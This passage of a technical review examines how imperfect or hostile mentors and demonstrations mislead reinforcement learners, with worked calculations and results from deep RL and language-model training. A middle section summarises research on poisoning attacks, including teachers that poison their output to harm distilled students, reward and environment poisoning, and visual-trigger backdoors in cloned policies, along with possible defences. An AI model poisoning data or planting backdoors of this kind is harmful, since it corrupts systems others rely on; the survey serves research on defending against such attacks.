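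In PoisonedDoors, the imitators scored −0.59, close to the −0.67 that the formula gives for four doors. Students that also learned from reward lost less, but still scored below those that learned from reward alone. The reward-only students didn't find the best policy either, as their score of 0 is what a student would get if it avoided the poisoned doors but never found the code. The teacher therefore wasn't the only obstacle to finding the code, but it led students into losses they would otherwise have avoided.

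ADVISOR, the method Weihs and colleagues propose, sets how closely the student follows the teacher in each state. It trains a second policy by imitation alone, using only what the student can see. The student imitates the teacher where this policy matches the teacher well, and learns mainly from reward elsewhere. In PoisonedDoors, the second policy can't predict which unlocked door the teacher will choose, so the teacher has little influence on the student's choice of door. The locked door's code is always the same, so a teacher consulted there could give advice that is easy to copy. This probably explains how the students learned the code when learning from reward alone failed.

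These experiments used learners that copy the teacher's actions. An implicit imitator would make a different mistake. Because the mentor found a reward of 2 behind every door it opened, the imitator would value the unlocked doors at 2 instead of −0.67. It would learn from its own trials that opening any one of them usually leads to a loss, so none of its actions would have the same results as the mentor's. The mentor's private information would therefore look like an ability the imitator lacks, which the feasibility test could in principle detect.

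Researchers still work on this problem, mostly in settings where they train the teacher. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that giving a teacher more information helps it learn faster and perform better, but can leave the student with a gap that imitation can't close. Its method hides this extra information from the teacher during training so the student can imitate what the teacher learns. *RAIL* (2026) also aims to produce teachers that students with less information can follow. An observer can't use either approach when its mentor is an independent agent.

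### Which errors more exploration corrects

No experiment compares all five behaviours on the same task, so any ranking is rough. The clearest harm comes from mentors that make a state or action look better than it is for the observer. In the islands and the different-action grid, observers without the right test did worse than learners with no mentor, and so did students that copied their teacher in PoisonedDoors. A mentor that only fails to show good routes does less damage, because the observer still has a policy that works and can find a better one through random exploration.

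| Mentor's behaviour | How it misleads the observer | Evidence | Does more exploration cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats one narrow path | States beside the path keep their low starting values | Highly trained pilots produced less reliable clones; moderately random mentors gave broader guidance | Yes, if the rate falls slowly enough, but a pure clone doesn't explore |
| Disagrees with the observer's best policy over a long stretch | The observer must cross many states without guidance | At one setting, success fell from 90% to 0% as fracture rose from 0.5 to 1.7 | Yes, but it may take about 100 times as many random actions |
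| Skirts a region beside a reward no one can reach | The observer imagines that the mentor's move leads to the reward | Observers without the confidence test consistently got stuck | Only with the confidence test |
| Makes moves the observer can't make | The observer values a state for a move it doesn't have | An unaided learner overtook the observer without the feasibility test | Not reliably without the feasibility test; after a rejected move, repair or long exploration may also be necessary |
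| Acts on private information | A copy averages over choices that only the mentor can tell apart | Imitators scored −0.59 in PoisonedDoors, against 0 for learning from reward alone | In principle, but the student may have to guess a whole code |

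## What could a hostile mentor achieve?

None of the mentors described so far set out to mislead. Price and Boutilier count unwilling agents as mentors and point out that an agent in a competitive setting may want to disguise its intentions, but they ran no experiment with a hostile mentor. How much harm a hostile mentor could do depends on what it controls.

A mentor may control only its own movements. A more powerful attacker can alter the recorded data a learner trains on, the rewards it receives or the environment. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey, also sorts attackers by aim. Some want the learner to adopt a particular policy, some only want to stop it learning the intended one, and some want it to fail in particular places, such as a roundabout exit. A mentor that controls only its own movements has to pursue these aims with true information,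 because every move the learner sees took place.

### Withholding the better route

Price and Boutilier did not analyze the worst such mentor, but their equations can be used to do so. Suppose the observer can make every move the mentor makes, knows its own reward and has plenty of data on the mentor. Suppose also that rewards are never negative and that the observer values anything it hasn't tried at zero. Each augmented backup then picks the best of several options available to the observer, so it can't raise any state's estimated value above its optimal value. The mentor therefore can't make a route look better than it is, and can mislead the observer only by not showing it better routes.

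An implicit imitator values the mentor's moves by its own reward, whatever the mentor wants, so disguising its goal wouldn't help a hostile mentor. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) studies this kind of disguise, in which an agent hides which of several reward functions it is pursuing, and relates it to making an agent hard to imitate.

A hostile mentor does more damage by showing the observer a poor route to a reward than by standing still. The observer gives untried routes a value of zero, so it ranks any route with a positive value above them. A mentor that stood still would do no harm, because the observer would learn as if it had no mentor.

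Suppose the office corridor were longer, while the door still led to the dock in two moves. An unaided robot would move at random until it first reached the dock, either along the corridor or through the room:

| Moves in the corridor | Value of the corridor route | Share of the optimal value lost | Chance that an unaided robot first reaches the dock through the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.78 | 47% | 80% |
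| 20 | 1.35 | 85% | 91% |
| 50 | 0.06 | 99% | 96% |

The chance in the last column is n/(n + 2), where n is the number of moves in the corridor. The worse the mentor's route, the more likely the robot would have been to find the better one alone. But after watching the mentor, the robot prefers the corridor in every row. With the rapidly halving exploration rate of the earlier example, its chance of ever opening the door stays at about 5%, however long the corridor is. As the corridor gets longer, the possible loss approaches the whole optimal value.

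The two-prize example gives a similar result, because the size of the smaller prize doesn't affect either learner's chance of finding the larger one. With five added squares and a smaller prize of 0.01 instead of 1, the unaided learner would average about 0.51 after 1,000 trips and the observer about 0.02. Price and Boutilier's point that a working solution is better than none matters little if the mentor has picked the least valuable one it could find.

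The mentor can do this much harm only under certain conditions. The environment must contain a poor route to a reward, and the mentor must know enough about the observer's reward to choose that route. The observer's starting values must also not be too high, or the robot would go through the door whatever route the mentor had shown it. Even a starting value of 3 would be high enough to cause this if the corridor were worth less than 3.

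An honest mentor would also protect the observer. Price and Boutilier's observer can watch several mentors, and its backup includes an extra term for each and keeps the largest. If one mentor regularly uses the door to reach the dock, the observer values the start at 9.0 regardless of what a hostile mentor does.

If the observer has little data, the mentor can make a route look better than it is. For example, it could have a run of lucky outcomes in a square and then never return, so that its record continues to overstate how good the square is. The confidence test limits this, because the observer's own experience can eventually outweigh a short record.

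A mentor with different abilities, such as the one with a pass for the office door, can make the observer overestimate the value of a state even when the observer has plenty of data. This continues until a feasibility test shows that the observer can't make the mentor's move. An honest mentor offers less protection in this case, because the backup keeps the largest value even if it is false.

### Performing well while teaching badly

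A mentor that takes a long corridor to mislead an observer also slows itself down. In *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020) showed that a group of mentors can avoid much of this delay when the observer only clones them. They trained two policies to reach a goal on a 10-by-10 grid quickly while making their average as slow as possible. Each trip follows one policy, chosen at random, and the record doesn't show which. The clone therefore learns the average of the two. Both policies include detours and pauses that slow them somewhat but slow the clone much more.

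Each step costs 1, and an optimal policy averages about −9:

| Mentors | Mentors' average return | Clone's average return |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to hinder cloning | −16.24 | −44.27 |
| Similar performance without that training | −16.74 | −16.67 |

The clones learned from a million recorded steps, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the result. But Zhan and colleagues also ran preliminary tests with clones that remembered earlier moves and could use them to infer which policy was active. They found little difference between these clones and their mentors. They conclude that mentors can't do much to stop an observer with a powerful enough model from copying them.

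These clones didn't learn from reward. An implicit imitator would treat the averaged moves as one option among several and could reject them once it had better estimates of its own actions.

No published experiment appears to have paired a hostile mentor that can only choose where it goes with an observer that also learns from its own reward. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers attacks through another agent's policy, as does a 2021 study by Wang and colleagues, described in *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (2022). But an attacker that shares an environment with the learner can change what happens to the learner as well as what the learner sees.

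### Teachers that poison their own output

Researchers have tested a closer case with language models. In *distillation*, a developer trains a student model on text from a teacher model. To stop rivals from copying the teacher this way, its owner can make it choose words that harm any student trained on them. The teacher controls only its own output, like a mentor that controls only its movements.

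In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), a teacher kept 70% accuracy while its students became less accurate than they would have been without distillation. Making the teacher's choice of words more random had the same effect only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that antidistillation sampling reduces student accuracy by about 40% when teacher accuracy falls by about 20%.

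Those figures describe students straight after distillation. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, also tested students that then learned from reward. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, using three levels of poisoning that reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%.

Right after distillation, the students trained on poisoned text did worse than one trained on clean text. After reinforcement learning, the students with the two lower levels of poisoning did almost as well as the clean-trained student. They also did better than a model trained on reward alone, so even the poisoned text had helped them. The damage persisted only at the highest level of poisoning, and Javaheri and colleagues attribute this to the teacher having become very bad.

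Learning from reward therefore undid most of the harm from moderate poisoning, at least in one small model. But antidistillation sampling is designed to lower a student's performance immediately after distillation. A teacher designed to narrow what the student tries later might do more lasting harm, and this experiment didn't test such a teacher.

### Changing the data or the environment

An attacker that can change the learner's data can use false information. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner that estimates both its rewards and the effects of its actions from a fixed record. The attacker knows the record and the learning algorithm but can change only the recorded rewards.

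Ma and colleagues prove that changing the recorded rewards can make the learner adopt any policy the attacker chooses, if the learner keeps a table of states and the record includes every action in every state. The further the chosen policy is from optimal, the more the attacker has to change the rewards. Measured by the square root of the sum of squares, the changes were about 12% and 3% of the size of the original rewards in two grid tasks, and 0.6% in a simulated vehicle task with 400 recorded steps. Ma and colleagues did not test any defences.

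Price and Boutilier's observer would escape this attack because it knows its rewards in advance, but that knowledge wouldn't protect it from an attacker that could also change where its actions lead. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha and Radanovic, 2020) analyses an attacker that can change both the rewards and the transitions in the learner's environment. It shows that under mild conditions this attacker can teach any policy it chooses, even to a learner that gathers its own experience.

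Other attacks alter the recorded behaviour. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack that reduces the variety of behaviour in the data. It altered 1% of the records, changing the states and actions by at most about 5% of their original size. Across three simulated robots and a driving task, learners lost 83% of their return on average, or 90% with a more sophisticated version of the attack. Behavioural clones lost about as much as learners that estimate values.

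An attacker with access to only 1% of the data could cause a 70% loss in one of the robot tasks. Zhou and colleagues also tried just deleting the rare sequences, which is their closest test to a mentor that withholds behaviour. Deletion did less damage than their full attack, which also distorted the record of common behaviour, so the 83% and 90% losses don't measure the effect of missing behaviour alone.

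Their theory supports the idea that poor coverage can do serious harm, because a bound on the learner's estimation error can grow exponentially with the length of the sequences the learner must get right. But a looser bound doesn't necessarily mean a larger error. Their measure of coverage also counts only actions that appear in the data, so it would miss the problem in a record that left out the office door completely.

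Zhou and colleagues then tested whether an existing anomaly detector could find the altered records. Its F1 score was 12.5%, compared with over 87% on other kinds of data. F1 combines the share of altered records the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The detector scored about as badly on clean versions of the robot data, so it may be unsuited to such data. Zhou and colleagues suggest possible defences, such as generating extra data for rare situations, but say robust defences against this kind of attack are largely unexplored.

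Demonstrations can be dangerous even when every recorded action is correct. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) studies attackers who add a visual marker to some of the recorded images so that the cloned policy learns to associate the marker with a particular action. The attacker can then use the marker to disrupt the deployed policy. A designer who checked only the demonstrated actions would not detect the attack.

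### Filtering bad demonstrations and bad advice

Some defences try to remove harmful demonstrations before the learner copies them. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) proposes weighting each demonstration and excluding those identified as adversarial. *Divide and Repair* (2023) keeps the usable parts of a demonstration instead of rejecting all of it. The paper warns that a smart adversary would probably notice that its attack had failed, and suggests modelling the contest between attacker and learner as a game.

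Neither method provides an obvious basis for rejecting a mentor that only withholds a route, because each trip along the corridor is a genuine demonstration of how to reach the dock. Filtering the demonstrations also can't add the missing route.

A learner with its own reward can instead judge advisers by their results. In *Peer Learning* (2023), Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues trained groups of agents that start as novices and recommend actions to one another. In one version, each learner keeps a trust score for every peer. After following a peer's advice, it updates that peer's score using the reward it receives plus the discounted value it expects from the next state, and it tends to follow peers with higher scores. The researchers report that the groups isolated malicious peers, while honest peers that performed poorly could still help the others.

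These peers give advice about the learner's current situation, so they have less control over what it sees than a mentor that chooses where to go. But the learner could still trust a peer that withholds the better route more than one that recommends it. At the start square on the office floor, a peer that recommends the corridor would get a trust score of about 4.78 for that advice, once the learner knew the corridor's value. A peer that recommends the door, which is the better route, would get zero until the learner found out what the room was worth.

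## Does the effect appear in neural networks trained for control tasks?

Most of the learners discussed so far stored a separate value for each action in each state. A deep reinforcement learner uses a neural network instead, so it can handle states it has never encountered, such as new combinations of a robot's joint angles. Each update to the network also changes its output for other states, so what it learns early from a mentor can affect its behaviour in states the mentor never visited.

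Wang and Liu (2022) state in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration Using Local Ensemble and Reparameterization* that low-quality demonstrations can trap a learner in a local optimum and may leave it worse off than a learner without demonstrations. They use this claim to motivate their method and do not present it as an experimental result. In the experiments below, poor demonstrations held some learners back, but when researchers also trained a learner without demonstrations, that learner usually did worse.

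### Three routes into the network

Demonstrations can shape a deep reinforcement learner in three ways, and many methods combine them.

A *copied starting policy* is a behavioural clone of the mentor that is then trained on reward. The later objective doesn't include the mentor, but the mentor still influences which actions the learner tries first, and the early training may have lasting effects on the network.

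The designer can also put the demonstrations in the *replay data*, a store of past moves from which the learner repeatedly draws training examples. If going north from the start led the mentor into the corridor, it will lead the learner there too. Correctly recorded moves therefore don't change which policy is best for a learner that estimates action values. But if the demonstrations include no trips through the door, the network has to extrapolate the value of going through it from its data on other moves.

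An *imitation term* in the objective penalises the learner for departing from the demonstrations or from a policy copied from them. The penalty applies as long as the term remains, no matter how much the learner finds out about the alternatives.

*Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance* (Jing, Ma and colleagues, 2019) says that early methods copied a starting policy from demonstrations or used the demonstrations as replay data. Researchers later added imitation terms so that the demonstrations would keep guiding the learner while it learned from reward.

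### How a fixed penalty moves the optimum

A common imitation term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the learner's policy π and the copied policy π₀. Gong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Regularized Policy Optimization with Imperfect Demonstrations*, write the objective as

J(π) = E [ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ log( π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ) ) ) ]

The learner loses reward when it takes an action more often than the copied policy would, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Designers include the penalty to keep the learner from losing the copied policy when it starts learning from reward.

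Suppose a learner makes a single choice between a prize of 1 and a prize of 2. The mentor nearly always took the smaller prize, so the copy takes the larger one only 1% of the time. If p is the probability that the learner takes the larger prize, the objective becomes

J(p) = 1 + p − λ [ p log(p / 0.01) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / 0.99) ]

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value of p:

p / (1 − p) = (0.01 / 0.99) × e^(1/λ)

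| Penalty strength λ | Best probability of taking the larger prize | Average prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 1.07 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 1.60 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 2.00 |
| 0 | 100% | 2.00 |

The calculation assumes the learner knows both prizes exactly, so more data wouldn't change these figures. With λ = 0.5, a learner that has tried the larger prize a million times should still choose the smaller one on 93% of its trips, because doing so maximizes the objective.

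The effect of a given λ depends on the size of the rewards. If the prizes were 10 and 20, a λ of 5 would have the same effect as 0.5 does here. The effect also depends on how rarely the mentor took the larger prize. If the copy took it once in 10,000 trips, a λ of 0.1 would give a best probability of 69% instead of 99.6%. If the copy never took it, the penalty for trying it would be infinite for any positive λ, so the learner's best policy would be never to take it.

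Jing and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the penalty depends on how much the learner and the mentor differ in how often they take each action in each state. If the mentor is imperfect, then under certain conditions any policy that training converges to earns less reward than the best one.

#### Telling bias from a failure to explore

Without the penalty, the objective is 1 + p, which is highest when the learner always takes the larger prize. But a learner that starts from the same copy at first takes that prize only once in 100 trips on average. If its policy didn't change in the meantime, it would have a 37% chance of missing the larger prize on all of its first 100 trips and a 0.004% chance of missing it on all of its first 1,000. More trips solve the problem of missing the larger prize, but they don't remove the bias from a fixed penalty.

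A designer who knew the best policy could check whether a learner had merely failed to explore by starting it close to that policy. If that were the only problem, the learner would stay there, whereas a learner with a λ of 0.5 would drift back to taking the smaller prize on 93% of its trips.

Early training can also harm a network when the objective is correct and the data include the better action. Gong and colleagues call this *primacy bias*, a term from a 2022 paper by Nikishin and colleagues. A network that has fitted its early experience too closely may learn poorly from later experience, even if it is good.

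### Varying the strength of the penalty

Gong and colleagues measured the effect of the penalty on four simulated tasks. HalfCheetah and Hopper are a two-legged and a one-legged running robot, Reach is a robot arm that moves to a target, and the fourth task is to turn a fixed-wing drone to a requested attitude. The demonstrations were imperfect in every task. For the drone they came from a PID controller, a standard feedback controller. Each learner started from a copy of the demonstrations and then learned from reward under a fixed penalty. The figures are averages over five runs, and higher is better in every column:

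| Penalty strength λ | HalfCheetah return | Hopper return | Reach return | Drone success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy only | 4,967 | 1,673 | −42.7 | 16.9% |
| 1 | 5,709 | 2,619 | −41.6 | 16.4% |
| 0.1 | 6,690 | 2,642 | −10.4 | 22.5% |
| 0.01 | 7,392 | 2,047 | −2.9 | 36.2% |
| 0.001 | 7,411 | 1,626 | −3.0 | 38.3% |
| 0.0001 | – | – | – | 26.8% |

With the strongest penalty, the learners in Reach and the drone task hardly improved on the copy. In Reach, reducing λ from 1 to 0.01 removed most of the remaining shortfall. A bias towards the mentor would produce these results, but a strong penalty could also have slowed learning within a fixed amount of training.

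In Hopper, weakening the penalty below 0.1 lowered the average return and made the runs vary more. The drone learner also did worse with very weak penalties, and its success rate with no penalty was 26%. The penalty therefore limited learners' improvement when it was strong, but it also kept some of them from losing a useful starting policy.

Gong and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the penalty lets a learner move away from the copy's performance. If rewards depend only on the state, the average reward per step can't differ from the copy's by more than

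R √(2H × KL)

where R is the size of the largest reward, H is the number of steps in an episode and KL is the divergence between the two policies. But two averages can never differ by more than 2R anyway. For an episode of 100 steps, the limit is lower than that only if the divergence is below 0.02, and the smallest divergence they measured after training was 0.06. The experiments are therefore much better evidence than the theorem.

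#### Better demonstrations and a fresh start

Gong and colleagues propose a method in which the improved learner records new demonstrations to replace worse ones, and the designer trains a new copy on the updated set. The new copy then learns from reward under the penalty, and the cycle repeats. With the penalty's strength fixed at λ = 0.1, the drone's success rate rose from 22% in the first round to 54%, 68% and 72% in the next three. The same penalty did much less harm when it kept the learner close to a better policy.

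The next experiment tested for primacy bias by removing the penalty and starting learners from copies of different quality. In both Hopper and the drone task, learners that started from better copies ended with higher scores. This shows that the starting policy matters even when the objective doesn't include the mentor. But a learner with a better start has less left to learn, so learners with worse starts might eventually have caught up.

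Comparing two ways to begin the next round gives stronger evidence. One learner continued from the policy it had already improved, while the other started from a new policy trained on the better demonstrations. The new policy could perform worse at first, but it led to a higher final success rate. A lasting effect of early training on poor data would explain this.

The new method beat learners with a fixed penalty on all four tasks, but the fixed penalty's λ wasn't always well chosen. In Reach, the new method scored −5.3 and a fixed penalty of 0.1 scored −10.4, but a fixed penalty of 0.01 scored −2.9 in the earlier comparison. Every learner in the main comparisons used demonstrations, so the results show that learners got stuck below what they could have reached with a weaker penalty or better demonstrations, but not that they did worse than they would have without demonstrations.

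### A four-legged robot that did worse with demonstrations

Jing and colleagues tested learners on six simulated control tasks. One learner had no demonstrations, while the others received one recorded trajectory from a partly trained policy. During training, learners received a reward only for reaching a certain point, such as moving a set distance. Jing and colleagues then scored them on each task's full original reward.

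Their clearest case of harm is Ant, a four-legged robot, where the demonstrating policy scored 1,942:

| Training method | Average score in Ant |
|---|---|
| Reward only, no demonstrations | −2,333 |
| Imitation only | 968 |
| Copied starting policy, then reward | −5,377 |
| Fixed penalty | −3,711 |
| Fixed penalty, with a trained classifier to measure the difference | −69 |
| Penalty that weakens during training | −117 |
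| Soft constraint | 2,646 |

The learners that started from a copied policy and those with the first kind of fixed penalty scored lower on average than the learner without demonstrations. However, the difference could be partly chance, because each method had about five runs and the scores varied so widely that their ranges overlap (±2,194 without demonstrations and ±1,683 with a copied start).

The result also differs from the office example, where the robot settles for a route that works as well as its mentor's. These learners finished thousands of points below their mentor. They failed to keep a workable policy, perhaps because their training reward was so rare and differed from the one the researchers used to score them.

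In the other tasks, the reward-only learner, which had no demonstrations, was a weak baseline. It scored 17 in Hopper and 1.5 in Walker2d, another walking robot, while the demonstrating policies scored 970 and 1,844. Jing and colleagues conclude that it failed to find a good policy on most of the tasks.

Jing and colleagues' own method, the soft constraint, doesn't penalise the learner while it stays within a set distance of the demonstrations. Only the reward counts inside that region, so the optimum doesn't move as long as the best policy lies within it. If the region is too small, the bias returns. In the choice between two prizes, always taking the larger one has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, from the policy that copies the demonstrator, so any smaller limit would prevent the learner from always taking the larger prize. Jing and colleagues also found that too tight a limit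 lowered the final score in HalfCheetah. They therefore widen the region during training.

### A demonstrator that never brakes

*Reinforcement Learning for Flow-Matching Policies* (Pfrommer, Huang and Sojoudi, 2025) gives an example of a failure to explore that occurs without a lasting penalty. Flow-matching policies turn random noise into a plan for a short series of actions, a design now common in general-purpose robots. In the example, a simulated unicycle has to reach a target. The demonstrator steers towards the target at a constant random speed between 0.2 and 1 metre per second, so it never brakes to a stop.

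Pfrommer and colleagues distinguish two faults in demonstrations. With *variation suboptimality*, the demonstrator acts well only some of the time, so the learner can improve by copying only the best attempts. With *support suboptimality*, the demonstrator would never follow the best plan.

One of their training methods gives each recorded plan a weight of e^(αR), where R is its reward, and trains the policy on the weighted record. The policy then generates new plans, and the process repeats. In theory, after E rounds the odds of one plan against another are their original odds multiplied by the ratio of their weights E times. For the choice between two prizes, this gives

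p / (1 − p) = (0.01 / 0.99) × e^(αE)

This is the formula for the penalised learner with αE in place of 1/λ, so each further round has the same effect as weakening the penalty. With α = 1, the learner takes the larger prize 2.7% of the time after one round, 60% after five and 99.6% after ten. More training therefore overcomes the influence of a mentor that acts well only occasionally. But if the mentor never took the larger prize, the learner's odds of taking it stay at zero however many rounds it trains.

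Pfrommer and colleagues added smooth random changes to the actions and to the length of the plan so that the learner could reach plans outside the demonstrations. They tested this with a reward for ending near the target at zero speed. Without the changes, the trained policies were still moving at the end. With them, the policies learned to brake, which no demonstration showed, and their final speed fell substantially. It fell almost to zero with a second method, which uses a learned model of the reward to compare several altered plans at a time.

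Across six reward functions, that second method generally incurred 50% to 85% less cost than a policy that only imitated the demonstrator. The experiment shows that when demonstrations lack some behaviour, a learner can perform worse than it would with more exploration. It didn't include a learner without demonstrations, so it doesn't show whether the same learner would have done better alone.

### Implicit imitation with a neural network

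Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, adapt Price and Boutilier's approach to neural networks. Their learner guesses the mentor's actions as in the version for agents with different abilities, but it now blends the mentor's transitions with its own instead of switching between them:

loss = Φ × (error on the mentor's move) + (1 − Φ) × (error on the learner's own move)

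The weight Φ lies between 0 and 1. The learner calculates it from three quantities:

- **Difference in value.** It compares its estimates for the mentor's action and its own. If they are equal, this factor is 1/2, and it approaches zero as its own action pulls ahead.
- **Training in the area.** It multiplies the first factor by log(1 + c) / log(1 + c_max), where c counts its updates around that state. With c_max at 150,000, the setting in the main experiments, this factor is 0.58 after 1,000 updates.
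- **Accuracy of the guessed action.** It caps the result at a lower value if it has never made a move much like the mentor's.

Both errors measure how well the network predicts future reward, so the objective doesn't reward the learner for resembling the mentor. As printed, though, the loss has some bias because it uses the reward from the learner's own move in both errors, even when the mentor's move leads to a different state and would earn a different reward.

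The main tests used five small games based on Atari titles. To produce mediocre mentors, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis trained several agents with DQN, a standard method that estimates action values with a neural network, and stopped each one at a target score lower than it would have reached with more training. They recorded two episodes from each mentor. They then trained the learner for 5 million steps and compared it with an ordinary DQN learner over ten runs.

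In four of the games, the learner with a mentor scored 24% to 130% higher than DQN. In Freeway, where DQN finds a good policy easily, the two performed about the same. The learner also beat its mentors, while three imitation-only methods did not. In Space Invaders, where the mentors scored 95, the learner scored 115 with 15,000 recorded transitions, 170 with 30,000 and 186 with 100,000.

In Space Invaders, the weight on the mentor's moves rose for about 1.5 million steps, stayed level for another million, and then fell almost to zero. Poor demonstrations therefore helped early in training and lost their influence as the learner began to outperform them.

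None of these results shows a learner stuck performing worse than it would without demonstrations. Training stopped after 5 million steps, so the results may show faster progress rather than a better final policy. In Space Invaders, the learners still had room to improve at that point.

The mentors were also easier to surpass than the one in the corridor. They came from several agents that behaved differently, so together they covered more of the game than one consistent mentor would. Because they were DQN agents stopped early, they probably showed stages that a DQN learner would pass through anyway, rather than a route away from the best policy. The learner also kept acting at random 1% of the time after its first 100,000 steps, which gave it about 49,000 random actions over the rest of training.

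#### When the learner can't copy the moves

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis also tested mentors whose moves the learner couldn't always make. In a 30-by-30 maze where the two shared only some actions, a learner that searched for bridges back to the mentor's path reached the best policy in 43,000 steps. The learner without bridges needed 90,000 steps and DQN 121,000.

In a second maze, the learner and mentor had no movement in common. The learner with bridges scored 0.95 after 211,000 steps, while the learner without them and DQN both scored about 0.83 after 300,000. In Price and Boutilier's different-action grid, by contrast, an observer without a feasibility test fell behind an unaided learner. The cap on Φ probably explains the difference. The learner without bridges never found actions that closely matched the mentor's moves, so it gave those moves little weight, and the demonstrations neither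 helped nor harmed it.

### Advice from a language model

Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, had the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 write short programs that solve tasks in a simulated grid of rooms, and used these programs as mentors. In the main task, the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door, drop the key and pick up a box in the next room. It receives a reward only if it finishes.

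Kadkol and Wong started with a program that solved the task with eight sub-skills. They made damaged versions by replacing one or two of five sub-skills with random actions, and trained a DQN learner on each version in two ways.

In *direct warmstart*, the learner first trains its action values on the program's successful episodes, so it initially favors the program's actions, including the bad ones. In *value warmstart*, it learns only the value of each state for an agent that acts roughly as the program does, then gives every action in a state the same starting value. On the office floor, the corridor and the door would both have a starting value of 4.78 from the start square, so the robot would not initially favor the corridor.

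Both learners also used the program to explore. They acted at random with probability ε/2 and followed the program with probability ε/2, where ε fell from 0.5 to 0.05 over the first fifth of training. After that, they still followed the program on 2.5% of moves.

With value warmstart, most learners whose program had one damaged sub-skill reached a return of about 0.9 within 500,000 steps. Damage to the box-finding sub-skill did the most harm. That program scored only about 0.2 by itself, but its learner eventually reached a return comparable to the others'. With two damaged sub-skills, the slowest learner, whose program moved at random instead of walking to the door or the box, levelled off at about 0.6. The learner without advice stayed near zero.

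Direct warmstart gave the learners a better start, but their returns then fell almost to zero between 500,000 and 1 million steps. Kadkol and Wong explain that the updates erased the copied behaviour before the learners had learned to compensate for the missing sub-skill. By 2 million steps, returns had recovered to between 0.4 and 0.7 for learners with one damaged sub-skill, but only to about 0.2 for a learner with two.

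These learners improved more slowly than those with value warmstart, and some may have stopped improving at a lower level. But the unaided learner never improved enough to provide evidence that the demonstrations had hindered learning.

The closest case to a learner stuck on bad advice came from an earlier test with direct warmstart, for which Kadkol and Wong wrote three programs by hand. The worst program reacted only to the square directly ahead and couldn't put the steps of the task in order. In two easier tasks, learners reached similar returns within a million steps whichever program they were given. In the main task, the learner with the worst program levelled off at a return near 0.1, while the learners with the other two programs started at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving. Even the worst program may have helped a little, because DQN without advice stayed near zero for most of its training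 on this task.

Like the arbitrary teachers in the parsing experiments, the damaged programs sometimes took the right action by accident. Programs that acted at random when picking up the key or unlocking the door still scored about 0.88 on their own. The task also has no mediocre alternative to a better solution, since the agent can't get the box without first unlocking the door.

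## Does it appear in language models trained on examples and then by reward?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first *pretrain* it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a *base model*. To make it better at mathematics or programming, they often add two more stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce written examples, such as worked solutions by people or by another model. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes its own solutions and a program checks them, typically giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

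A language model trained on examples and then by reward starts the reward stage from a copied policy, as the learner does in the control tasks. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and fine-tuning on the examples is behavioural cloning of whoever wrote them. If every example uses the same method, the model may rarely try another when it starts learning from reward.

The parallel is limited because pretraining text comes from very many authors rather than one agent. A base model has often seen both the corridor and the door, so narrow examples may make the door less likely without ruling it out. The model also usually has no separate exploration rate. It explores by sampling from its own probabilities, so the probability of a method determines how often the model tries it.

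### The chance of sampling a rare method

If the examples leave a correct method with probability p per sample, the chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Samples | p = one in a thousand | p = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 0.0008% |
| 256 | 23% | 0.03% |
| 1,024 | 64% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

If a method has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in each sample, it takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the chance is one in a million, it takes about 3 million. A method is that rare if it requires two unlikely choices, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance, as the larger prize does in the two-prize example.

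Many of the studies below use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of solutions to each problem and scores each one against the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one solution in a group of eight is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38 each, so a single success has a strong effect. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero. The model therefore learns nothing from the problems that most need a new method, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

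Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained a model on 2,000 problems, drawing eight samples for each of 128 problems at every step. A given problem therefore gets about 800 samples in 1,600 steps. A solution that the model produces once in a thousand samples has a 55% chance of appearing by then, and one that it produces once in a million has a 0.08% chance. A method that works on every problem is more likely to appear, because any of the 1,024 samples in a step could use it. Even if the model used it only once in a million samples, it would appear about once in 1,000 steps.

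These figures assume that p stays the same during training. Much of the dispute over reinforcement learning in language models is about whether p changes.

### Base models that catch up

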